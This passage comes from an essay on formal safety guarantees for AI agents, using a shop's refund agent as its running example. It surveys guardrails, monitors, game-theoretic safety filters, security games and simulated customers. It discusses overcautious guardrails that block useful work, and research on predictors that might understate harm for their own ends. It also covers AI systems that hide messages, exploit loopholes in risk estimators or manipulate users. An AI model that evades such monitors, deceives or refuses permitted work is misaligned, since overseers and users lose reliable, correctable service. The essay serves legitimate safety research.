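A second theorem drops the independence assumption. Its bound holds at every moment with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. The calculation goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. For the guarantee to hold, $\alpha$ must be smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the three theories started out equally likely and the shop wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below about 1.7%. The third theory is then kept and the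 bound is 90%, so the agent probably couldn't ask for the photographs.

Bengio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment with a simulated gambling machine. The machine had ten arms and exploded if a payout went above a threshold. There were 1,024 theories about how the payouts worked, and one of them was true. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ in between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories. For the theorem to give 95% confidence in this experiment, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00005, which is well into the cautious range.

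More data would help in the kettle example if the theories predicted different observations. But two theories might both predict that a customer will go silent, one because the customer is satisfied and the other because the customer is discouraged. If they make the same predictions about everything the shop records, collecting more records won't change their relative probability. A guardrail would have no evidence for dropping the second theory, and would go on treating silence as harm as long as it kept it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with theories that differ only on whether harm occurred or was merely recorded. Their six open problems include overcaution and the possibility that an agent might find loopholes in the risk estimator.

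The theorem also requires the true theory to be among the candidates. That was easy to arrange for a simulated gambling machine, but nobody can write down the true theory of a shop's customers. Without the true theory, the learner can still converge on the candidates that best match the recorded data, but the theorem no longer bounds the true probability of harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training could produce a predictor that understates harm to serve a goal of its own. It proves that this is unlikely under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. The training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero, Bengio's organisation, wants to use the predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

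One part of the design that could help with people is a separate step before training. This step labels most text as something that somebody said, and writes only direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses as facts. If a customer writes "that's fine, thanks", the data would record that the customer wrote this, and the predictor would have to infer whether the customer is satisfied. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for this step but no algorithm. Their guarantee is also relative to what the available data support. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the predictor could still underestimate how many customers give up.

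### Learned simulators in use

Most world models that developers now attach to language agents are at level 1. Before the agent acts, a language model predicts the consequences, and a guardrail may block the action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks.

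Blocking raised the safety score on the digital tasks by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100 for all four models. It also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and three of the four models completed less of their work. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model and fell for three. When the agent could choose whether to consult the predictor, safety on the digital tasks fell for two models.

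The predictors also missed many risky actions, especially when predicting several steps ahead. Their overall accuracy could still be high, because most actions are harmless and a predictor that labels every action safe is usually right.

Some of the safety gain didn't come from foresight. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with irrelevant text for one model, the safety score rose another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and task completion dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. These tests covered problems such as information leaks and household hazards, which are easier to define than misleading a customer.

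Better predictions would not necessarily support a guarantee. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely from justifying confidence that a system stays safe when conditions change. The second task requires knowledge of causes. For example, a shop's records might show that customers who receive long replies give up more often. Long replies may discourage them, or difficult claims may get long replies and would have failed anyway. A model could use these records to predict accurately who will give up, but we still wouldn't know whether a shorter reply would have helped.

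### The dispute over modelling people

Some people who otherwise favour formal verification criticised the proposal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued that somebody would still have to show that the world model matches reality, and that the time would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong and why.

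Andrew Dickson, another critic, argued that the most serious AI risks involve people and are too complex to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, a modeller would need to know whether the reader will post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. It isn't clear whose minds the model should include. Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect the data needed to start such a model. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

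Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied that a model can be accurate without being exact, as the limit on the water tank's inflow is. This answers the point about brain data. The rule for safe following distances describes the driver in front with a single braking limit and needs no brain data.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is partly right, because writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. But engineers can see from it what to measure, as the recordings of pilots' responses around Boston showed. This only helps if there is something to measure. The shop could write down an assumption about what a customer believes and still have no good way to check it.

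Ammann's second reply was that a developer could verify a system for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In one design, the verifier only has to show that for the next two steps or so, a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety. The third reply was that a runtime monitor can trigger the backup.

Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and, as Mitsch and Platzer's work shows, a monitor can check whether its condition holds. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea in the later discussion, but was too quick to say that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

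But monitors and backups are much harder to apply to beliefs. If the refund agent misleads a customer on Monday, the customer may say nothing, and the claim may expire a month later. Verifying the agent's next two messages doesn't cover that month unless the model also represents what the customer now believes. The shop could audit its agent's replies every week, write to everyone who received a false one and reopen their claims. This would make many errors recoverable without a model of psychology, because the replies only need to be checked against the shop's policy. A later correction wouldn't help someone who has already acted on bad medical advice, though.

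Ammann described guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain systems that might be unsafe to interact with directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. Another commenter, who had studied program synthesis, asked how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or how to specify that an AI must not exploit it. Hatfield-Dodds also rejected the idea that anyone could build sound over-approximations that still prove something useful.

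This objection still applies to an agent that can write freely. A model that allows every real reaction to every message must include the customer who takes "your refund has been approved" for a scam and ignores it. If the model allows that reaction to every message, P3 is again unprovable. A narrower model needs evidence about how people react to messages that nobody has sent yet. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that an agent should measure its model's error as it operates and mark unfamiliar situations as uncertified. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut where it has never encountered forklift traffic, and the verifier withholds approval. A language agent would face similar situations continually, because it writes new messages all day.

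Another of Ammann's suggestions avoids modeling psychology. If a verifier proves that an AI's solution is the only correct one, the AI can only choose whether to give it. Ammann proposed this to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, but it also leaves little room for manipulation. It suits problems with a single right answer, such as some engineering calculations, but not tasks like replying to an upset customer, where there is no unique correct wording.

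Ammann also conceded much of the critics' case about people. Guaranteed safe AI works best where the science is solid. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individuals do, unless their actions average out across many people. Ammann did not consider it promising for chatbots.

That exception is useful. Electricity grids, for example, already depend on the combined demand of millions of people. For the refund agent, if 10,000 customers each have an independent 6% chance of dropping a valid claim, the total will usually be between about 550 and 650, because individual variation mostly averages out. But one agent writes to all of them, so a change in the agent can affect every customer at once. If a software update makes its replies slightly colder and the chance rises to 9%, about 900 customers will drop valid claims.

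Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, and powerful general AI to show that it is important. Ammann answered that verified software and infrastructure would reduce the damage such AI could do, even if nobody could verify the AI's conversations. That is a reasonable case for the research, but the refund agent still has no guarantee for P3.

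### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple designed and first directed. Its original aims, set out in a thesis in early 2024, were to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

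ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from that November, announced that ARIA had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research and broadened its work on general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple's reason was that AI was advancing faster than expected, so commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the cancelled phase was meant to develop. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

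*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, put the redirected money at £18 million and added a second reason for redirecting it, which was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and earlier projects had shown that verified software can resist attack. Neither document gives the difficulty of modelling people as a reason for the change. The list of possible later applications still includes robots in human environments, hospital triage and epidemics, but not conversational agents.

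Ammann says that verification of scientific models, such as those of epidemics, ecosystems and the economy, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. An epidemic model might combine hospital records, a survey of social contacts and an estimate of how many people will stay at home when told to. A proof of consistency could show that these parts don't contradict each other, but not that people will stay at home. A model that assumes they will go out could be just as consistent.

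## People as opponents in a game

The proofs about pilots and drivers covered the worst that a person could do within assumed limits. Game theory generalises this idea by treating the environment as an opponent and determining what the system can achieve against every move the opponent could choose. The opponent may be imaginary, used to make sure that a proof covers every case. It may also be a real person, such as a bidder or a poacher, whose interests help predict what they will do.

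### A game between an AI system and its user

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies worst-case control to conversations. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl harms nobody at that moment, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

Bajcsy and Fisac's game tracks the state of the world, the person's internal state (their beliefs and intentions), and the AI system's internal state, $z$, which might be a chatbot's numerical encoding of the conversation so far. The person acts by typing a message, rating a reply or buying something, and the system acts by writing or by operating software. Each action can change all three states, so the game can in principle represent a system that shifts what its users want. Because the system can't observe the person's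 beliefs, Bajcsy and Fisac analyze the game in terms of $z$, which contains whatever the system has inferred about the person and the world.

The designer has to supply a failure set and, for each of the system's internal states, a set of allowed human actions. The failure set contains the internal states in which the system assesses that the person may have come to serious harm. The widest set of allowed actions contains everything a person could do. A narrower one might leave out actions by which people knowingly harm themselves.

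A margin $\ell(z)$ measures the distance from failure and is negative inside the failure set. The value of a starting state $z_0$ is

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\text{AI strategy}}\; \min_{\text{human behaviour}}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(z_t).$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the smallest margin reached during a conversation. It then minimizes that margin over all the ways the person is allowed to behave, and maximizes this worst case over the AI's strategies. If the result is zero or more, the system can stay out of the failure set whatever the person does within the allowed set. The states where this holds make up the safe set.

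Suppose a refund claim expires in $d$ days, the refund agent still needs $k$ answers from the customer, and the customer takes at most 7 days to give each one. The worst-case margin is $V = d - 7k$ days. With 20 days left and two answers needed, the margin is 6 days and the claim is safe. If the agent adds an unnecessary third question, the margin falls to −1. A check of that message alone would find nothing wrong because no deadline has passed, but the agent can no longer be sure of finishing in time.

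Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter to prevent such moves. A monitor checks whether a fallback strategy could still keep the person safe after the agent's proposed action. If not, the fallback acts instead. In the example, the filter would block the third question and ask one of the two necessary ones. They prove that a system that starts in a state the monitor accepts will never enter the failure set, whatever the agent proposes and whatever the person does within the allowed set. This holds even if the fallback is weak, but the filter then has to intervene more often.

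The theorem needs an accurate monitor. Bajcsy and Fisac give an equation for computing the value step by step, and it averages over what the system may observe next. A strict guarantee would have to use the worst observation, because an average can hide a bad case.

### What the customer may do

The result in the deadline example depends on the 7-day limit for customers' answers. If customers may take as long as they like, no claim that needs even one more answer is safe, and the agent has to pay at once.

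Property P3, that the agent never leads a customer to give up a valid claim, is harder still because it involves beliefs. As with the nondeterministic models of customers, almost no free message is provably safe if the customer may do or believe anything. For example, a request for a photograph of a cracked kettle is unsafe if the allowed set includes a customer who reads it as a refusal and gives up. If the designer removes that customer from the set, the same request from the same agent counts as safe, so the proof depends on excluding that customer.

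The game lets the designer rule out human actions more precisely than a fixed limit does, such as the 5 seconds assumed for pilots, because the actions it allows can depend on the conversation. Following the suggestion about people who knowingly harm themselves, the designer could assume that customers don't drop a claim once they know that it is valid and how to pursue it. But people do drop such claims, since they may not think $40 is worth an afternoon of paperwork.

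This assumption also depends on what the customer knows according to the agent's internal state. Suppose the agent wrongly treats opened goods as non-refundable and tells the customer so. Its internal state then contains no valid claim and no failure, so the theorem holds even though the customer loses $40. Bajcsy and Fisac recognise the general problem, noting that a car can detect a collision but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may not detect its effect on the user. Their guarantee therefore covers failures that the system can infer, which may not include all the harm that occurs.

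They suggest using a language model to generate many possible human reactions when building the allowed set. This could reveal cases the designer missed, but it couldn't show that none are missing. Unlike a prediction of typical behaviour, a wide set also protects people who react in ways that are rare in the training data.

### Guardrails trained on consequences

Nobody can calculate the value of every possible conversation exactly. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a team that includes Bajcsy and Fisac, trained a language model to estimate it. A simulator plays out each action and reports the margin that results, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The model learns by trial and error to give every action $a$ a score:

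$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next states of the world and the system, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The score is almost equal to the smaller of two numbers, the next margin and the best score available after that. A danger several steps ahead therefore lowers the score of the action that leads towards it. A negative score triggers an intervention, and the action with the highest score serves as the fallback.

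The formula has no minimum over human behaviour. Any people are part of the simulator, which determines how they behave, so there is no longer a worst-case opponent.

The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small model of about a billion parameters that can supervise other models without retraining. Pandya and colleagues tested it in three simulated settings. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

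| Setting | Who played the human | Comparison | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: steer a car past two obstacles using text descriptions | Nobody | 39.5% (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) | 77.3% |
| E-commerce: bring a shopping cart under $50 before checkout | Nobody | 62.5% (the same small model before training) | 87.5% |
| Driver assistance: advise an ordinary driver | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% (driver alone) | 64.2% |
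| Driver assistance: advise a driver who listens only to urgent advice | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% (driver alone) | 41.6% |

The driving result is the strongest. A guardrail trained the same way but given the car's exact position succeeded in 85.2% of runs, only about 8 percentage points more than ReGuard, which works from text. Pandya and colleagues also tried a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. It often warned too late for the car to steer away, which supports their case for predicting further ahead.

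The e-commerce test used only eight starting carts, so the improvement was from five successes to seven. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

In the driver-assistance tests, ReGuard received the correct steering action and only had to persuade the driver to take it. It intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the driver who needed convincing. With the second driver, it learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters, but that driver still failed in 57.1% of runs. These results show that one language model can influence another, but not how a human driver would respond to the same messages.

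ReGuard's monitor was also too optimistic. It identified as unsafe only 56% of the driving actions after which its own fallback failed to prevent an accident. A safety proof has to rule out this kind of error. Pandya and colleagues state that they provide no formal guarantee, and that their method needs simulators that report harm reliably, which many tasks lack.

### Learned estimates carry no proof

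Robotics has the same difficulty with learned values. The standard exact method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, traditionally calculates the value on a grid of states, which becomes impossibly large with many variables. Neural networks can handle more variables, but Tabbara (2025) points out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that neither the learned value nor its accompanying policy is guaranteed to be correct.

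If the learned value is too high, an unsafe state may count as safe. *ConDR* (2026) therefore trains the network to favor underestimates, which should make this mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out.

Another approach is to test the learned safe set on random states and shrink it until the test supports a statistical claim. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), the claim is that, with confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states in the set are unsafe. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and a shop starts 10,000 conversations from states in the set, about 100 could start from unsafe ones. The claim applies only if the conversations resemble the tested sample, which a new product or style of reply could change. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) certified a learned filter statistically, but only in a simulation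 of a vehicle meeting a pedestrian.

A learned filter can sometimes be proved safe after training. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) gives conditions that a verifier can check and that prove the filter safe if they hold. For a conversation, the verifier would still need to know which human replies to cover. Bajcsy and Fisac themselves expect that, for the foreseeable future, learned systems will probably offer only statistical assurances, which are weaker than a conditional guarantee like the one for the water tank.

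### Opponents who want something

The imaginary opponent in a worst-case proof aims only to cause failure. Some real opponents come close to this. Suppose one guard protects two gates. The defender loses 3 if an attack succeeds at gate A and 1 if it succeeds at gate B, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. This game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain always equals the other's loss.

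If the guard always stands at A, the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 1. If the guard instead chooses at random each day and stands at A three-quarters of the time, an attack succeeds a quarter of the time at A and three-quarters of the time at B. The average loss is 0.75 at either gate. This way of choosing is the minimax strategy, which makes the largest expected loss as small as possible. The average loss stays at or below 0.75 even if the attacker knows the guard's percentages. The defender needs to know the gates and what each is worth, but nothing about the attacker's psychology.

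The limit would also hold against someone who wasn't hostile, but minimax may be wasteful against a person who partly wants the same thing. Suppose paying a claim unchecked costs the shop an average of $5, because some claims are false. Asking for a photograph avoids that cost, but if a customer with a valid claim then gives up, the shop loses $50 in future business. Against an opponent who may do anything, the shop should never ask, because its worst loss is $50 if it asks and $5 if it doesn't. But most customers want their refund and will send the photograph.

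If the shop relies on this shared interest, it saves money but no longer has a guaranteed limit on its expected loss. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can't push a minimax player's expected loss above the guaranteed limit, but when interests overlap, a mistake can hurt both sides. A customer who wants the refund but misunderstands the request loses $40, and the shop loses $50. With these figures, asking is worse for the shop than paying without checking if more than one customer in ten gives up, so the shop has to measure how customers behave.

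The distinction also matters when developers train language models against simulated attackers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sets up a zero-sum game in which an attacker writes prompts, a defender replies, and a third model scores the reply. The paper proves that the defender would be fully secure at an exact equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, but acknowledges that such an equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The defender's security would also depend on the accuracy of the scores. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that such games aren't zero-sum and gives each side its own objective.

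### Attackers who make mistakes

Between an opponent who may do anything and one who always acts in their own best interest, there are people who usually choose well and sometimes don't. Economists describe them with the quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. If option $i$ is worth $U_i$ to a person, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

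The number $\lambda$ is the person's precision. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0. With a precision of 1, the person chooses the better option with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73. That probability is 0.5 with a precision of 0 and 0.98 with a precision of 4. The effect of a given precision depends on the units of value. If the better option is worth 10 instead of 1, a person with a precision of 1 is almost certain to choose it.

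The US Coast Guard began using this model in April 2011 to schedule patrol boats in the port of Boston. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes this as the model's first real-world use in security. Earlier programs for Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals assumed a perfectly rational attacker. All of these programs use a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker observes it before choosing a target.

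An and colleagues chose the precision without estimating it from real attacks on the port. With the values they had assigned to Boston's targets, an attacker with a precision of 0.5 chose almost at random, and one with a precision of 4 nearly always chose the best target. They picked 1.5 because it gave the best average result for attackers across that range. They also assumed a zero-sum game for simplicity, although a terrorist might regard the publicity from a failed attack as a gain.

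After the change, patrols no longer followed an obvious weekly pattern, and a Coast Guard team playing attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity, which had no documented reports before. The crews had also received better guidance, so the schedule may not be the only cause of these improvements. This evidence does not show whether attackers choose targets as the model predicts.

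### Limiting the loss when the model is wrong

Volunteers in online experiments have tested the model more directly. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared it with a method called MATCH, which doesn't predict the attacker's choice. MATCH starts from the attacker's best target, $q$, and limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker picks some other target $j$:

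$$U_d(q) - U_d(j) \le \beta\,\big(U_a(q) - U_a(j)\big).$$

Here $U_d$ and $U_a$ are the expected values for the defender and the attacker. With $\beta = 1$, if the attacker loses 2 points by choosing a worse target, the defender loses at most 2 points. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives the same protection as preparing for the worst case, and setting it very high amounts to assuming the attacker is rational.

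In the experiments, 363 people played 8,823 games in which they chose one of eight gates to attack. They knew the rewards, the penalties and the probability of a guard at each gate, and could earn bonuses for good choices. Over 100 new sets of rewards, MATCH did significantly better than the quantal response strategy in 42 and significantly worse in 6. The quantal response predictions failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of the 100. A wrong prediction hurts the defender because the defender puts few guards where the model expects few attacks.

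Pita and colleagues then estimated a new precision for each of 15 sets where MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, but the predictions still failed the test in all 15. A precision measured in one situation was therefore a poor guide to another, even within the same task.

Supporters of modelling replied with a better model. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the quantal response formula but replaced the expected value of a gate with a simple weighted sum:

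$$-9.85 \times \text{chance of a guard} + 0.37 \times \text{reward} + 0.15 \times \text{penalty}.$$

Penalties are negative numbers, so a larger penalty lowers the sum. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points discourages attackers about as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points. The new model passed the test of fit for 51% of the reward sets, while the old model passed for 8%, fewer than the 17% that Pita and colleagues had found.

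The improved model also led to better defences. Against online workers, it significantly beat MATCH in 13 of 22 reward sets and lost in one. Nguyen and colleagues then tested it against 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, using the weights they had estimated from the online workers, and it won 6 and lost 3. In a larger game with 24 targets, it won 8 and lost 3. With new weights estimated from that game, it won 11 and lost 1. The model helped the defender most when the data came from the same kind of people doing the same task.

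These results favour modelling if the aim is good average performance. If the aim is a guarantee, the limit in MATCH has an advantage that the experiments don't measure, because it follows from arithmetic and holds for any gate the attacker chooses, provided that the values for both sides are right. The weighted sum has no such limit, and it still failed the test of fit for about half of the reward sets.

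However, a wrong model doesn't always do much harm. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) took a strategy designed for an attacker with a precision of 2 and tested it against 18 simulated attackers, including some that followed quite different rules. Compared with a strategy designed for a perfectly rational attacker, it did better in 12 cases, about the same in 2 and slightly worse in 4.

The shop could limit its customers' losses in a similar way. If the agent pays $20 of a $40 claim at once and the rest after receiving a photograph, a customer with a valid claim who gives up loses at most $20. This doesn't establish P3, but it limits the harm regardless of why customers give up.

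### Patrols against poachers

Attacks on ports and airports are too rare to provide much data for modelling attackers. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) notes that poaching is frequent enough to provide such data, and that poachers spend less time than terrorists watching patrols and planning each attack.

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) trained a model on ranger records from parks in Uganda and Cambodia. They sent rangers to areas the model rated as high, medium or low risk, without telling them the ratings. In the second trial at Murchison Falls in Uganda, rangers found signs of poaching in 17 of 36 high-risk squares, each a kilometre across, and in 1 of 13 low-risk squares. In the first trial at Srepok in Cambodia, they found signs in 14 of 42 high-risk squares and none of the 36 low-risk squares. Rangers at Srepok removed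 more than a thousand snares in the first month, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month.

The tests showed that the model could rank places by risk. They didn't test the game that turns these predictions into patrol routes. The same paper reports that routes which allow for uncertainty increase snare detection by 30% on average, but this figure comes from scoring the routes with the model's own predictions.

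The game also assumed a separate poacher in each square who responds only to patrols there. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) found in real poaching data that more patrols in one area reduced poaching there in the next period, but that poachers moved to neighbouring areas. A patrol route planned square by square doesn't account for this movement, so it could shift snares around the park without reducing their number.

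Evidence that patrols help animals is also thin. The review *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation* (2026) includes 15 studies that linked patrols to wildlife abundance. Only five of them also reported a reduction in a poaching threat, and only three of those five used a comparison to assess it.

### Rules under which honesty pays

The patrol planner takes the opponent's interests as given and looks for the best response. In mechanism design, the designer instead chooses the rules of the game so that people who follow their own interests produce the result the designer wants. If this succeeds, a guarantee about the outcome needs no detailed model of each person's beliefs.

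The classic example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $50 to you. If you bid $60 and the highest rival bid is $55, you win and pay $55, $5 more than it is worth to you. If you bid $40 and the highest rival bid is $45, you lose a painting you could have had for $45. In every other case, bidding $60 or $40 does no better than $50, because your bid decides only whether you win, not what you pay.

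Bidding your true value is therefore best whatever the others do. The proof doesn't require you to guess their values or assume that they are rational, so it seems to offer the kind of guarantee that verification needs. If everyone bids this way, the painting goes to the person who values it most, but this outcome depends on the assumption that each bidder recognises the best strategy and uses it.

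Experimenters can set an item's value to participants by promising to buy it back at a given price. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin used this method in the 1980s and found that many participants in second-price auctions persistently bid more than the item was worth to them. Overbidding is a hard mistake to learn from. If you bid $60 for a painting worth $50 to you, you lose money only when the highest rival bid is between $50 and $60. If that bid is $30, you pay $30, make a $20 profit and have no reason to think you did anything wrong.

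The same researchers found that people did much better in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. The best strategy, staying in until the price reaches your value, is equivalent but easier to see, because if the item is worth $50 to you, staying in past $50 can only lead to a loss. In theory, the two auctions give people the same incentives, but people behave differently in them, so a proof about incentives can't show by itself what people will do.

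A shop can discourage false refund claims without judging who is honest. Suppose it refunds $40 for a cracked kettle only if the customer sends the kettle back, and the shop pays the postage. A customer with a cracked kettle gives up something useless and receives $40. A customer with a working kettle would have to give up something worth about $40 to them, so they gain nothing by lying. Software can enforce this rule.

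The argument works less well for P3. A customer with a cracked kettle has a financial reason to return it, but may not find a box or get to a post office. If the agent writes in its explanation that most returns are rejected, some honest customers will also keep their cracked kettles, although the rule and its incentives are the same.

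## Language models playing the user

A shop can watch real customers to find out whether its agent's wording makes honest ones give up, but that takes time, and some customers may lose money. Developers therefore often test agents with a user simulator, a program that plays the customer. Today this is usually a language model given a description of the customer and their goal. Developers don't have to write down limits on human behaviour, and the simulator can answer any message the agent writes, unlike a fixed assumption such as the pilot's 5 seconds.

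### A customer with hidden instructions

Much of this work builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test set in a fictional online shop and a fictional airline. In one of its 165 tasks, a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The model is also told that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The agent being tested doesn't see these instructions. It has the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing the order database, and it must find out the rest by asking her.

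When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. Here the agent passes if its only change was to return the water bottle and its replies included the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The program doesn't check how the agent reached that result, so an agent that returns the bottle without first asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and still passes.

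The environment model in this test consists of a database and a simulated customer. The database is ordinary code, so the same action always has the same effect. Each customer message is a random sample from a language model. The refund agent's properties P1 and P2 depend only on the database, while P3, which requires that the agent never lead a customer to give up a valid claim, depends on the customer.

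Because the simulated customer words things differently each time, testers can repeat a task to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimated chance that it succeeds in all of $k$ trials is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a 75% chance of succeeding once but only a 21% chance of succeeding four times out of four. GPT-4o, the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, passed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single trial, but its average chance of passing a task eight times out of eight was below 25%.

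In real technical support, the customer also has to do things. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added tasks in which a customer's phone has lost its connection, perhaps because it is in airplane mode, and only the customer can change the setting. The simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and operating a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled everything itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

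The phone also makes the simulated customer's reports more accurate, since the customer can read the status bar instead of making something up. Reviewers who checked conversations by hand found simulator errors in 16% of the phone-support conversations, compared with 40% for the shop and 47% for the airline. Errors that made the task impossible to complete occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively.

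### The case for simulated customers

User simulators are older than large language models. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant et al., 2026) cites work on them from 1997, and researchers have long used them to train and test dialogue systems. Early simulators typically followed rules and worked through a fixed agenda, according to *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu et al., 2026). A tester could in principle list everything such a simulator might do, which made it closer to a plant model than later simulators are. But it couldn't respond sensibly to a message its rules didn't cover.

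Simulated conversations are also cheap. One run through all 279 tasks in τ²-bench cost about $40. Studies with people take weeks of planning, recruitment and analysis, while developers may change an AI product weekly or even daily (Sun, Lu and colleagues, *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, 2025). A simulator can present the same customer to the old and new versions of an agent. For this reason, newer tests such as *T1-Bench* (2026) still use a simulated customer, and no people are involved while the test runs.

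Testers can also create situations that might take months to turn up in practice. Barres and colleagues combined 15 groups of faults into 2,285 support tasks. They could give the same problem to different simulated users, such as an office administrator who is patient or a retired librarian who is easily flustered and doesn't know what a VPN is.

Some failures that simulators uncover resemble violations of P3. Yao and colleagues note that an agent may quote a wrong price, which may lead the simulated customer to cancel or exchange an item. The database then ends up in the wrong state, and the test records a failure.

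The agent's replies in a simulated conversation are also genuine. If the refund agent falsely tells a simulated customer that opened goods are not refundable, the shop learns that its agent can make this false claim, without having to assume anything about human behaviour. The shop does need such assumptions to estimate how often real customers would get that reply and what they would do next.

### The same tasks with people

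In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulators stand in for people. They gave the 165 τ-bench tasks to 451 people in the United States, who read the customer's instructions, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 and then rated it. Three separate groups did every task, so the researchers could also compare people with one another. They then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent.

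They summarise the results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of the scores compare behaviour, using about 20 measures such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the similarity is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates on easier and harder tasks, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator.

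| Score | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
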